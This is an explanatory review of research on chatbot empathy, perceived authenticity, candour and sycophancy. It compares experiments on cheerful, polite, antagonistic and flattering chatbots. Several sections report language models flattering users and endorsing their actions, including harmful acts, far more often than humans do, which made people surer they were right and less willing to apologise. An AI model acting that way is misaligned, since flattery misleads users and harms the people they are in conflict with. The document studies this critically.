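If lost authenticity stopped sympathy from increasing trust in the chatbot, sympathy should have increased trust in the physician, who lost no authenticity. It did not do so significantly. However, the model predicts that the physician's warmth would raise intention by only 0.20 to 0.29 points, which an experiment with about 90 people per group could easily miss. The result therefore neither confirms nor refutes the explanation that lost authenticity cancelled the benefit of sympathy.

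The results also fit mind perception theory less well than Seitz suggests. The theory places claims to understand nearer to Agency, yet "I can well understand your concerns" reduced the chatbot's perceived authenticity at least as much as "I feel sorry for you". One possible reason is that the empathetic chatbot also wrote "I can empathize well with your situation now", which sounds like a claim about feeling. Another is that people doubted a button-driven script understood anything. A later experiment with replies from language models gives more support to the distinction between understanding and feeling. *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, from British Friends of the Hebrew University, reports that people preferred replies they thought a human had written, especially when the replies expressed shared feeling or care and not just understanding.

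### Cheerfulness and broken expectations

A chatbot can also claim pleasant feelings, such as being delighted to help. Han, Yin and Zhang's *Bots with Feelings* (2022) reports three experiments on cheerful customer service, detailed in Georgia Tech's *Cheerful Chatbots Don't Necessarily Improve Customer Service* (2022). In the first, 155 people sought help with an item missing from an order. The agent was either a person or a bot, and was either neutral or cheerful, with words like "happy" and extra exclamation marks. Cheerfulness improved ratings of the service when the agent was a person but made no difference when it was a bot.

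In the second experiment, 88 people imagined returning a textbook to a neutral or cheerful bot. Those who wanted a friendly relationship with a service agent tended to appreciate the cheerful bot, while those who just wanted to complete the transaction rated the service lower. This split may explain why average results so often show no effect. But participants reported their preferences after the chat, and 88 people is a small sample for comparing subgroups, so this finding needs more support than the first.

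Han and colleagues used the third experiment, with 177 students, to look for the reason. They propose that a cheerful message has two effects. People catch some of the good mood, much as they do from a cheerful person, but the message also violates their expectation that machines have no emotions. Elizabeth Han explains in Delve's *Why Friendly AI Chatbots Don't Always Deliver Five-Star Customer Service* that the two effects cancel each other out. Seitz's explanation has the same structure, although Seitz studied sympathy for a frightened patient and measured authenticity instead of surprise.

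The two explanations lead to different predictions. Surprise should wear off as people get used to chatbots that say they are delighted, but a judgement that the delight is pretended could last as long as people believe that software feels nothing. Seitz thinks that people who grow up with fluent chatbots may credit them with feelings, or that greater familiarity may make people more aware that they are dealing with software.

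### Whether newer chatbots still seem fake

Seitz's chatbots belong to an older generation and sent everyone the same condolences. Seitz suggests that sympathy might feel more authentic if a chatbot offered it only after correctly recognising what someone was feeling. Language models do this far better than scripts. That could make ill-fitting replies less common, but it would not remove the doubt about whether there is any feeling behind them.

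Chatbots still use this wording. For *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth* (Bhat and Long, 2025), Maalvika Bhat tried the same ten prompts on six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Replika. Emotionally affirming language was normal in all six. Claude, for example, often answered troubled messages with "That must have been hard", and told a lonely user "I'm here for you". These phrases make much the same claims as the ones that made Seitz's chatbots seem less authentic.

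Several recent papers address questions close to Seitz's but don't repeat the experiments. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) compared the empathy that people perceive in relationship advice from humans and from language models. Perceived empathy isn't quite the same as authenticity, though. In Seitz's pre-test, people rated the chatbots with added messages as more empathetic than the plain one, but in the main experiment those chatbots seemed less authentic. Newer technology hasn't removed the reaction for everyone, since some participants in the visible-thinking experiment also found a language model's sympathy fake.

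Branch and Covaci (2026), in *Who Cares?*, had GPT-5.2 answer the same requests in an empathic style and in a neutral, procedural one. They did not test the replies on users, but one example shows a kind of insincerity that doesn't depend on whether machines feel. A government chatbot tells someone whose application was rejected, "I'm sorry you're dealing with that", and so appears to take the applicant's side while speaking for the office that turned them down. The same sentence would be slightly insincere from a human clerk. A neutral reply that asks for the rejection notice and offers to find the reason and the appeal deadline avoids this problem and may also be more useful.

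### Sympathy without feeling or effort

Some critics think it matters little whether users notice anything wrong. Sherry Turkle, who studies how people relate to technology, wrote in 2007 that companions able to express emotions and desires would bring "a crisis of authenticity" (recounted in Lopez Torres, 2024, *Authenticity In The Age Of AI*). On this view, even convincing simulated care is a poor substitute for real care, and users who never doubt it are, if anything, worse off than those who do.

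Bhat and Long make a similar argument about design. They call the illusion that a system understands feelings "emotional plausibility" and the user's recognition that it isn't sentient "emotional truth". A chatbot that creates the illusion without encouraging the recognition spreads what they call affective misinformation. The user ends up believing that the chatbot cares, even though every factual statement in its reply may be correct.

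This is a little hard to reconcile with Seitz's results, because people who find a machine's sympathy fake haven't been taken in by it. Bhat and Long answer that people can know a machine is artificial and still feel that it understands them. They cite school pupils who described ChatGPT as "understanding" while acknowledging that it was artificial. That seems psychologically right, but it weakens the charge of misinformation, since the pupils' stated beliefs were accurate. The charge is stronger for young children and people with dementia, who may not be able to keep in mind that the machine is artificial.

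The psychologist Anat Perry objects that a machine gives up nothing when it offers sympathy. "Empathy is hard work", Perry said in a lecture that The Justice's *Psychology department colloquium* (2026) describes, and people value it partly because a human has only so much energy to give. If a friend spends a whole evening with the woman who lost the job, she learns that the friend will give something up for her and will probably be there next month too. Perry's paper *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) argues that empathy changes people's expectations of closeness and commitment in this way, and that the signal weakens when empathy takes little effort or is automated.

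Perry's argument would apply even to a machine that had feelings, if it could attend to millions of people at once without strain. Some experimental evidence supports the argument. Perry (2026), in *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, reports that when experimenters varied the effort involved, the human effort that people perceived strongly predicted how much empathy, trust and support they felt. Separate experiments test how much the AI label itself matters. Still, effort can't be all that people want from sympathy, since someone awake with worry at three in the morning may prefer an effortless reply right away to one that took more effort but came at breakfast.

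### The reply from the recipient's side

In *In praise of empathic AI*, Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024) ask whether people who receive a machine's expressions of empathy feel heard and cared for, and leave aside whether the machine can be empathic. They think such expressions could do considerable good. People tire of giving empathy, avoid giving it to strangers and give more of it to their own group. In the researchers' informal trials, ChatGPT did none of these things. They found its replies impressive even though it said it could not share feelings as humans do.

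Some people compare chatbots to fiction. A television viewer can grieve for a character without believing that anyone has died, and a user might feel comforted in the same way. If so, sympathy need not be sincere to work. The comparison has limits, because a character in a drama doesn't address the viewer by name and offer advice about chest pain. When a chatbot does this, the user has a practical reason to ask whether it is genuine.

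Studies that compare AI's replies with people's also leave a gap. *ChatGPT perceived to be more empathetic than human crisis responders*, from the University of Toronto, describes four experiments in which participants judged the compassion in written replies to various scenarios. Judging a reply to somebody else's trouble is different from receiving one about your own, and Inzlicht and colleagues had already said that the recipient's view matters more.

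They concede much to the critics. They say that using empathic AI without telling people what it is would be "dishonest and manipulative". They accept that people may feel most cared for when someone has chosen to make an effort for them, but leave the question open. They also worry that AI's tireless sympathy could make ordinary friends seem ungenerous. The two sides therefore agree more than their titles suggest, and disagree mainly over whether comfort has enough value on its own when the user knows there is probably no feeling behind it.

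### What companion users call authentic

Some long-term users of AI companions reject the word "fake". Lopez Torres interviewed 20 Replika users in 2022, with follow-ups in 2023. All knew that their companion was an AI. They usually used "fake" to mean insincere or two-faced, and several thought this described people better than it described Replika. One said that an AI is more trustworthy because "it can't lie to you".

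Another user guessed that about a quarter of the companion's replies were scripted but did not mind, because a cheering reply on a bad day meant it was "doing its work as a friend". This user judged sincerity by whether the companion did what it was there to do, and gave little weight to whether it felt anything. By that standard, Seitz's offers of help should seem sincere, and sympathy need not seem fake.

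Lopez Torres argues that authenticity depends on users' effort as well as on the app. One man watched films with his companion by typing in what was happening on the screen, so a 90-minute film took about three hours. Others ignored mistakes or learned which words set off canned replies. One user asked a companion what it had eaten for breakfast and, when it said a banana, pictured it in a virtual world "actually eating the banana". Seitz's participants might well have rated that answer lower for pretending, but this user treated it as part of a shared fiction, much as Inzlicht and colleagues would expect.

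The interviews show that some people find a machine's sympathy authentic, but not how many do. Lopez Torres recruited from online communities for Replika users and asked for people who had "a special relationship" with it, so anyone who had found it fake in the first week was unlikely to reply. Some of the users' reasons are also mistaken, since a chatbot can say things that aren't true, as the banana example shows.

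Users' sense of authenticity was also fragile. Too many canned replies led some users to talk to their companion less or give up on it, and those who left mostly blamed technical limits and constant changes to the app. One had used it for over a year and, after updates to the AI, found it "a lot more artificial". The user was still willing, up to a point, to put effort into the relationship, but the company could change the companion without asking.

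## The case that an AI should be willing to disagree

A chatbot that never pretends to have feelings can still tell people only what they want to hear. Some researchers and designers therefore want an AI to be candid, which means saying what is true, or what it judges to be true, even when the user would rather not hear it. They argue that agreement means little from a partner who would agree with anything, and that people think harder when someone challenges them.

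The point about agreement is partly arithmetic. Suppose the woman who lost the job has rewritten her budget answers, and there is a 50% chance that they are good. If a chatbot praises everything, its praise leaves that chance at 50%. A more critical chatbot might praise 90% of good answers and 20% of weak ones. If it praises hers, the chance that they are good rises to:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 82%

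A chatbot that praises 95% of good answers and 80% of weak ones is slightly selective, but its praise raises the chance that an answer is good only to 54%. She can't see these rates, so she may mistake the lenient chatbot for the critical one and go into her next interview 82% sure of answers that have a 54% chance of being good.

A chatbot that always disagreed would be no better a judge than one that always agreed, since it would object whether or not the user was right. But this reasoning applies only to verdicts. Even a chatbot that flatters its user might explain how to set out a budget, and the user could check the explanation herself.

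### Why praise can be unwelcome

Candour is more practical if people want more than praise, and the psychologist William Swann's self-verification theory gives some reason to think they do. According to the theory, people want others to see them as they see themselves, even if they think badly of themselves. A stable self-view helps them predict how others will behave, so a compliment that contradicts it can be unsettling.

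*The Saboteur Within* (Ashokkumar and Swann, 2020) describes experiments in which people chose between meeting someone who had evaluated them favourably and someone who had been critical. Those with a low opinion of themselves liked the favourable evaluation at first, then grew wary of it and tended to choose the critic. One explained that the critic "seems to know more about me". When the experimenters hurried them, or had them rehearse a phone number while choosing, they picked the admirer. People seem to like praise immediately but need time and attention to check whether it fits them.

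Swann (1997) counted more than a dozen replications in different laboratories. People with a good opinion of themselves can also find praise excessive. *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy* (Kwang and Swann, 2010) cites a study of married couples in which such people were less intimate with spouses who judged them either negatively or extremely positively.

Kwang and Swann's analysis of the research found that people want both praise and confirmation, and that each desire affects different kinds of response. Some earlier reviewers had concluded that the desire for praise affects how people feel about feedback but not what they think of it. If the same is true of feedback from chatbots, a user could enjoy flattery while doubting it, and a questionnaire that measured only enjoyment would not detect the doubt.

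The risk of rejection also affects whether people want praise or confirmation of how they see themselves. People who are dating prefer partners who admire them, whatever they think of themselves. The preference for confirmation appears in marriage, where a partner is less likely to leave. A chatbot can't leave, so the theory seems to predict that its users will feel unusually free to want an unflattering opinion.

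But self-verification theory gives only limited support for candour, because people may want confirmation of a belief that is false. If the woman believes she is hopeless at interviews, the theory predicts that she will welcome a chatbot that agrees, even though its agreement could be as false as praise. For people in her position, Ashokkumar and Swann suggest a more useful response, which accepts part of their view of themselves while drawing attention to something better. A chatbot could tell her that she did stumble over the budget questions, but that the panel had still picked her for the final round.

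### What people expect honesty to cost

Designers may hesitate to build a candid chatbot because they expect users to dislike it. In *You can handle the truth* (2018), Emma Levine and Taya Cohen tested how well people predict the effects of honesty. In one experiment, they told some participants to be completely honest with everyone in their lives for three days, and others to focus on being kind or on being conscious of how they communicated. In another, participants honestly answered personal and potentially difficult questions in front of someone close to them. In a third, participants gave negative feedback to someone close to them.

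In every experiment, honesty was more pleasant and brought people closer to others than they had expected, according to UChicago News' *People can afford to be more honest than they think*. A designer who assumes that frank replies will drive users away could be making the same mistake.

However, people who find honesty better than they expected may still find tact more pleasant. Two of the experiments also involved people who were already close and could rely on years of goodwill when a remark stung. A chatbot's user has little or no such history with it.

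Le and Chopik (2025), in *Harnessing the benefits of honesty*, conclude that feedback helps relationships and personal growth, especially when the speaker gives it in a way that makes the other person receptive. But needlessly hurting someone, for instance by saying that you dislike their present, can damage a relationship.

Le (2025) reports in *Expressed and perceived honesty benefits relationships even when couples are not accurate* that people can benefit from a partner's honesty even when they misjudge it. This is a slight problem for people who want candid AI, because if perceived honesty is enough to improve a relationship, a chatbot could gain users' trust with a blunt manner and occasional harmless criticism while still flattering them about everything important.

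### Liking one chatbot and learning from another

In Hall and Hart's experiment, *Does AI Encourage Lax Thinking* (2026), 438 people each chose a romantic or relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One chatbot validated the person's view, another questioned it, and the third was a popular model in its default state.

Lee (2026) summarises the results in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article whose title means roughly "It is people who choose the AI that agrees". People found the validating chatbot more appealing, enjoyed talking to it more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer answers and developed their thoughts more fully. Lee gives the direction of these differences but not their size, so it is hard to weigh the lost enjoyment against the extra thought.

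Enjoyment and mental effort both count as engagement, but people enjoyed the validating chatbot more and put more mental effort into the challenging one. A company that tracks return visits would prefer the validating chatbot, while a teacher might well prefer the challenging one. Most users get the default chatbot, which resembled the validating one in appeal, enjoyment and mental effort. This is probably in part because developers train models on the ratings of people who tend to prefer agreement.

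Too much agreement in a conversation about a relationship can also harm someone who isn't there. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes research in which advice from a sycophantic chatbot made people surer that they were right and less likely to apologise. Some people say they have made major decisions on AI advice, such as leaving a job or a partner. In a South Korean survey of 1,019 recent users of generative AI, cited by Lee, 44.1% had used it for help with mental health or psychological problems, and 17.8% of that group said they had made such a decision. The survey doesn't show whether the AI had simply agreed with them.

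Hall and Hart's results are good evidence that being challenged makes people write more, but weaker evidence that it makes them think better. A question or an objection calls for a longer answer than "that's understandable", and someone who writes three paragraphs in reply may be defending a position instead of reconsidering it. Participants also reported their own learning, and they may feel that they learned a lot because the conversation was hard work. A better test would be to check a month later whether they had understood the other person more accurately, preferably by asking the other person.

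Extra effort doesn't reliably help people remember more, either. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Helen Weixu Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes six ways of making a chatbot deliberately less convenient, such as requiring more input from the user or restricting access to the text it generates. All six made the 24 participants work harder, take longer and feel more ownership of the result, but the effects on what they could later recall or recognise were less consistent. These obstacles were not disagreements, so the findings may not carry over, but Hall and Hart's measures of effort might also be unreliable guides to what people remember.

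### Three ways to object to a hamburger

Disagreement can also backfire because of how a chatbot expresses it. Reactance is psychologists' term for the irritation and resistance people feel when a message seems to threaten their freedom to think or choose. In *Polite But Boring*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) looked for a way to correct people without provoking reactance or boring them.

In the study, 158 people in the United States imagined two situations in which they were about to ignore good advice. One choice mainly affected themselves, such as eating fast food for dinner despite high blood pressure, and the other affected society, such as flying when they could have taken a train. Participants told a chatbot what they intended to do, and GPT-4o wrote one or two sentences to steer them towards the recommended choice.

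In the direct version, the chatbot gave orders, such as "You should not use a hosepipe", followed by the approved alternative. In the polite version, it made suggestions and sometimes said that it respected the user's choice. In the third version, which the researchers call verbal leakage, it seemed to let its disapproval slip and then correct itself, such as by calling a new television "a, um, less necessary" purchase. The chatbot disagreed with the user in all three versions, and each participant interacted with only one.

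| Response (ratings from 1 to 7) | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Attention and stopping to think | 3.28 | 3.39 | 3.48 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Answers describing a change of plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |
| Answers describing no effect on the plan | 52% | 27% | 40% |

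Politeness was the most persuasive style and caused the least anger and sense of threat. About a third of the answers from people who used the polite chatbot described a change of plan, compared with about a ninth for the direct one. The statistical test treats each person's two answers as if they came from different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is, but a cautious correction would probably still leave a real difference (p of about 0.04).

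Reactance sometimes made people resist good advice. One person wanted to stay up watching television "just to spite the algorithm", while admitting that it was correct. But the average anger score was low for every style. The polite chatbot may have had an unfair advantage, because at least some of its messages gave reasons, such as health or a smaller carbon footprint, while the direct chatbot just told people what to do. A direct chatbot that gave reasons might have done better.

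The evidence that politeness bores people is weaker than the evidence that it persuades them. The polite chatbot surprised people less than the other two did, and many called it bland, generic or scripted. But the three styles did not differ significantly in how much they caught people's attention or made them stop and think. The loss of engagement is therefore clearest in people's comments. One participant complained that the polite chatbot had told them what it thought they wanted to hear, although it had disagreed with them, so a soft manner can evidently make even a correction look like flattery.

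Verbal leakage made the chatbot seem more human, and several participants compared it to a friend, sometimes a sarcastic one. One participant said they didn't want to disappoint it even though it was a robot. But the researchers had staged this frankness by instructing the model to make verbal slips, so it had no suppressed opinion to reveal. The technique may increase social presence by making a chatbot less authentic, and some participants disliked it for roughly that reason. One was annoyed that it was "trying so hard" to convey human emotion when it could have been giving useful information.

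Reminding people that they are free to refuse may be a simpler way to combine frankness with respect. Cox and colleagues cite research by Carpenter and Pascual on requests between people, in which a direct request followed by this reminder seemed less threatening than a plain direct request or a polite one. People also complied with it more often. The woman's chatbot could tell her plainly that the budget questions were her weak point, then add that it is up to her whether to work on them now.

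### Antagonism by design

In *Antagonistic AI* (2024), Alice Cai, Ian Arawjo and Elena Glassman propose that designers should consider systems that are confrontational, disagreeable or even rude. They suggest that such systems might push people to face their assumptions, become more resilient or practise setting boundaries. The proposal draws on exploratory work and a workshop where participants invented fictional products, so it doesn't measure whether such systems have these benefits.

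A little evidence comes from robots. Cox and colleagues mention a study by Rea and colleagues in which people exercised harder with an impolite robot coach, while polite robots seemed friendly but sometimes disingenuous. Exercise is a favourable case for impoliteness because the person has already chosen the goal and expects a coach to push. The study is much weaker evidence of how someone would respond to rudeness about their marriage.

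Cai, Arawjo and Glassman say that responsible antagonism depends on consent, context and framing. Consent probably matters most. Someone who asks a chatbot to attack a business plan has chosen to hear objections, so they should feel less threat to their freedom. They also know not to take the objections as a verdict, because the chatbot would have attacked any plan. It can still help them test the plan, since they can weigh each objection on its merits, but like a flatterer who would praise any plan, it is a poor judge of whether the plan is good.

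### When someone needs comfort

Consent is harder to rely on when someone is upset. A person who chose a tough chatbot in January may not remember or want that setting on the night of a break-up in June. Lee, who thinks default chatbots should push back more often, accepts that a chatbot could be accurate but cruel if it starts by arguing with someone after a hard day.

Even mild disapproval can hurt. One participant in the feedback experiment felt shamed by the verbal-leakage chatbot's comment on an imaginary meal and said they would probably be too upset to eat. The same comment might hurt someone with an eating disorder much more.

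Comfort and candour conflict less if they come at different times. The chatbot can sympathise with the woman that evening and leave the budget questions until the next day, when she may be more willing to use the criticism. But waiting can do harm if she is about to act. If she is writing an angry email to the panel at midnight, the next morning will be too late to question her account of the interview.

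## Do people notice flattery?

Flattery would do less harm if people saw through it. The woman who lost the job would hear that she had interviewed brilliantly, suspect that the chatbot tells everyone this, and trust it less. Perceived authenticity would then limit sycophancy, and companies would have a commercial reason to build more candid chatbots. Results from two studies seem to conflict on whether people do see through flattery. In one, a gushing chatbot seemed less sincere when it agreed with people. In the other, people trusted a chatbot more when it took their side, and apparently didn't notice that it was flattering them.

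A sycophantic reply can praise the user, agree with them, or do both. "What a perceptive point, you're absolutely right about the panel" does both. "Panels often favour internal candidates, and several details in your account fit that pattern" only agrees, and it sounds like analysis.

### Praise and agreement in a chat about driverless cars

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, separately varied the manner of an agent's replies, which they call demeanour, and the position the replies take, which they call stance. In their experiment, 224 people in the United States discussed driverless cars with an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agent first gave a balanced overview and asked for the person's opinion. One version then adapted its stance, telling supporters only about benefits and sceptics only about risks, while the other kept giving both sides whatever the person thought.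 Both versions came in a complimentary form, with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", and a neutral, professional one. Each person talked to one of these four agents, for about six minutes on average.

Praise made the agent feel more present, which fits the case for warmth. Social presence averaged 4.10 out of 7 with the complimentary agents and 3.56 with the neutral ones. To measure authenticity, the researchers asked whether the agent seemed artificial, insincere or "pretending something just to please its users", then reversed the scores so that higher scores meant greater authenticity.

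| Agent's manner | Adapted to the user's view | Stayed balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Praising | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement lowered authenticity by about half a point when the agent also praised the user and raised it by about 0.4 points when it didn't. These effects nearly cancel out, so researchers who hadn't varied praise would probably have concluded that people don't care whether an agent agrees with them. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept a single friendly signal without much thought, but suspect a motive when praise and agreement come together.

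The written comments fit this explanation. Twenty-six people who talked to the praising, adapting agent were sceptical of it, and one compared it to a "yes man". The researchers had instructed one man's agent to agree with whatever he said, and it did so without praising him. He did not think it was programmed to agree. He thought he "was making good points about the future of driverless cars".

Agreement also made the conversation more comfortable. On a seven-point scale, reactance, or irritation at feeling pushed, averaged 2.09 with the adapting agents and 2.75 with the balanced ones. Both averages are low, and the balanced agents weren't instructed to tell anyone they were wrong. Apparently, hearing the other side again after giving an opinion was enough to annoy people slightly. People who felt less reactance tended to find the agent more competent and to want to use it again.

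The authenticity result is fragile. The interaction between praise and agreement explains only about 2% of the variation in authenticity ratings (p = 0.033). A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that agreement doesn't significantly lower ratings when the agent gives praise (p ≈ 0.09) or raise them when it doesn't (p ≈ 0.19). So there is some evidence that praise changes how agreement comes across, but much less that agreement makes a neutral agent seem more sincere.

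Participants also barely noticed the differences between the agents. They rated the praising agents 4.97 for warmth, compliments and similar qualities, and the neutral ones 4.81. Sun and Wang report that this gap is significant (p = 0.012), but with standard errors of 0.11 it should be well within chance, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong. When asked whether the agent had adjusted its opinions to match theirs, people gave the adapting agents, which presented one side, 4.58 and the balanced ones, which presented both, 4.01, only a modest difference. Sun and Wang used this question to check that their instructions had worked, but it is also their most direct measure of whether people notice sycophancy. One man even said that the agent that praised him and adapted to his opinions had made points that "pleasantly countered my statements".

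The topic may be part of the reason. Sun and Wang chose driverless cars because opinion about them was evenly divided, and few people have much at stake in a short chat about them. People might be more alert to flattery in advice about a quarrel with a partner, or they might want it more.

### How often models take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied quarrels of this kind in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They first measured how often 11 language models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. They tested the models on 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts such as faking a signature, and 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong.

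According to the paper's summary, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The breakdown shows that this is a gap in percentage points. On the requests for advice, humans endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models averaged 48 points higher, at 87%, which is more than twice the human rate. A 48% relative increase would have put the models at only 58%. On the Reddit posts, the models endorsed 51% and humans 0%, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful acts, and the average of 48, 51 and 47 is the 49 given in the summary.

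The human rate on the Reddit posts is 0% because the researchers selected posts where the forum had decided against the writer, so any judge who sometimes disagreed with the forum would score higher. The percentages for the other two sets leave out replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. For a typical model, that left about 885 of the 3,027 replies to requests for advice. In an earlier preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also calculated clear endorsements as a share of all replies. By that measure, most models still endorsed users more often than humans did, but two of the smaller ones did so less often. The tendency is therefore widespread, but 87% is not the chance that a given reply will endorse what the user did.

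### What agreement does to people in a conflict

In two of the experiments that followed, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum. In each conflict, GPT-4o had sided with the person who posted it, but the forum had not. Participants read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done in the imagined conflict. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds.

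| Experiment | People | Change in feeling "in the right" | Change in willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply credited to a human or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The changes compare sycophantic replies with critical ones, in points on a seven-point scale. Repair meant apologising, doing something to improve the situation or changing one's behaviour. The effects were smallest when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they knew far more about these than the chatbot did. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

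People still preferred the sycophantic replies. They rated these replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and trusted their source more. In the live chats, they were 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again for similar questions. Hall and Hart's participants were also more eager to return to a chatbot that validated them.

In the live experiment, the researchers told the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the gap may therefore come from harsh replies that made people doubt themselves, and people unsurprisingly trusted a supportive chatbot more than one that condemned them. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because people often read neutral replies as quiet approval. If they are right, a chatbot may have to criticise users openly to avoid seeming to endorse what they did.

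### Whether the flattering chatbot seemed objective

According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), participants reported that the sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots were objective "at the same rate", which suggests that they couldn't tell when an AI was being too agreeable. The published evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because it comes from a GPT-4o search of participants' written impressions. For the preprint, the researchers had GPT-4o look for remarks that the AI was objective, fair or unbiased, and it found them in 7% of impressions of the sycophantic AI and 8% of impressions of the non-sycophantic one (p = 0.18).

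More than nine in ten participants therefore didn't mention objectivity, and Cheng and colleagues call the analysis limited. In the live chats, both chatbots were also designed to be one-sided, so someone who noticed the bias in both would have rated them equally. The result doesn't show that people were fooled, although some clearly were, including a participant who praised the sycophantic AI for "helpful guidance free from bias".

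Better evidence comes from the experiment in which participants rated how objective their adviser was. Sycophancy had a larger effect on those who thought the adviser more objective, making them surer that they were right and less willing to repair the conflict. The researchers measured these impressions rather than assigning them, so the link may not be causal. But it is what one would expect if agreement is most persuasive when people think it is impartial.

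### Why both studies may be right

The sycophantic models in Cheng and colleagues' research rarely told users directly that they were right. Stanford gives the example of a user who asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to a girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire", and then described an interest in the "true dynamics" of the relationship. The reply excuses the lie without complimenting the user. In this way it resembles Sun and Wang's neutral, adapting agent, which people rated the most authentic of the four.

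The two studies are therefore compatible if overt praise draws attention to agreement and neutral wording disguises it. One of the *Science* paper's own results points the same way. In the first experiment with imagined conflicts, some replies had the tone of a close friend and others sounded more like a machine. Participants also rated their moral trust in the adviser, including whether it was truthful and genuine, which is close to perceived authenticity. According to the preprint, the friendly tone raised moral trust by 0.41 points when the reply was critical. When the reply took the user's side, the change was:

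0.41 − 0.63 = −0.22

Among 804 people, friendliness helped a critic and slightly hurt a flatterer, as in Sun and Wang's experiment. The evidence is still modest, because the *Science* paper gives the interaction as −0.57 instead of −0.63, which only just reaches significance, and because a friendly tone is not quite the same as praise.

However, the friendly tone did not significantly change how much the reply influenced people's judgement of the conflict. Even when a flattering source with a friendly tone lost a little moral trust, its readers still became surer that they were right. This seriously weakens the idea that authenticity protects people, because they can find a source slightly less genuine and still believe its reply.

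Agreement is also hard to notice because much of it consists of leaving things out. Unlike a compliment, a missing point of view isn't on the screen, so users can only notice it if they think of it themselves. In the live experiment, fewer than 10% of the sycophantic chatbot's messages raised the other person's point of view, a far smaller share than for the critical chatbot.

### Tests that separate flattery from agreement

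To develop the questionnaire in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had people read conversations between a user and a chatbot that was either highly sycophantic or inclined to challenge the user. Readers easily told the two kinds of chatbot apart. The sycophantic ones scored 2.3 standard deviations higher on the questionnaire in one study of 291 people and about 1.6 higher in another of 295.

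In the study, readers' impressions of sycophancy had three parts, each related to trust in a different way. In the statements below, "A" is the user.

| Part of sycophancy | Example statement | Correlation with trust in the two studies |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | "Supported A's viewpoint" | −0.01 and 0.02 |
| Obsequiousness | "Showed excessive flattery" | −0.26 and −0.34 |
| Excitement | "Appeared excited to engage with A" | 0.24 and 0.25 |

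Readers who thought the chatbot was more obsequious trusted it less, but those who thought it agreed more uncritically trusted it about as much as anyone else. This is probably the most direct support for reconciling the two earlier studies in this way. However, the word "excessive" may explain part of the link between obsequiousness and lower trust. It is already a criticism, so people who distrusted a chatbot for another reason may have been more willing to agree that its flattery was excessive.

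These readers also had an advantage over ordinary users because they were looking at flattery of someone else, which is easier to spot. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 novices each solved problems with both a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. Half noticed no difference. One said that when you are "stuck in your head", you follow the same path and don't notice. The study was small and the task was demanding, but it suggests that taking part in a conversation makes sycophancy harder to spot.

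The amount of validation matters as well as the kind. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, graded replies to people's problems from less to more validating. Perceived sycophancy increased with each level, as intended, but trust and perceived competence rose at first and then fell. People seem to welcome some validation and become suspicious only when there is a lot of it.

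Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found no such penalty. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of a GPT model. One version put accuracy first, one had no special instructions, one was mildly sycophantic, and one was instructed to put agreement ahead of the facts. Participants rated the accurate version lowest for respect and satisfaction. They rated the most sycophantic version about as highly as the one with no special instructions for trust, respect and satisfaction.

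This does not necessarily contradict Yu and Rau, because the most sycophantic version in Naveed and Fain's study differed from the milder one mainly in ways that users would struggle to see. In automated tests, both versions validated users in 94% of replies. The extreme version more often accepted a user's assumptions without question (72% against 59%) and more often told both sides of the same conflict that they were not in the wrong (63% of conflicts against 41%). A user who sees only one side cannot know that the other would have received the same reassurance.

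Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed tone as well as agreement, so they can't say which change made the accurate version less popular. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues mostly avoided this problem in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) by giving three chatbots the same instructions about tone. One agreed with the user, one stayed neutral and one offered counterarguments. In one of their studies, 500 people had a short conversation with each unlabeled chatbot, then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to.

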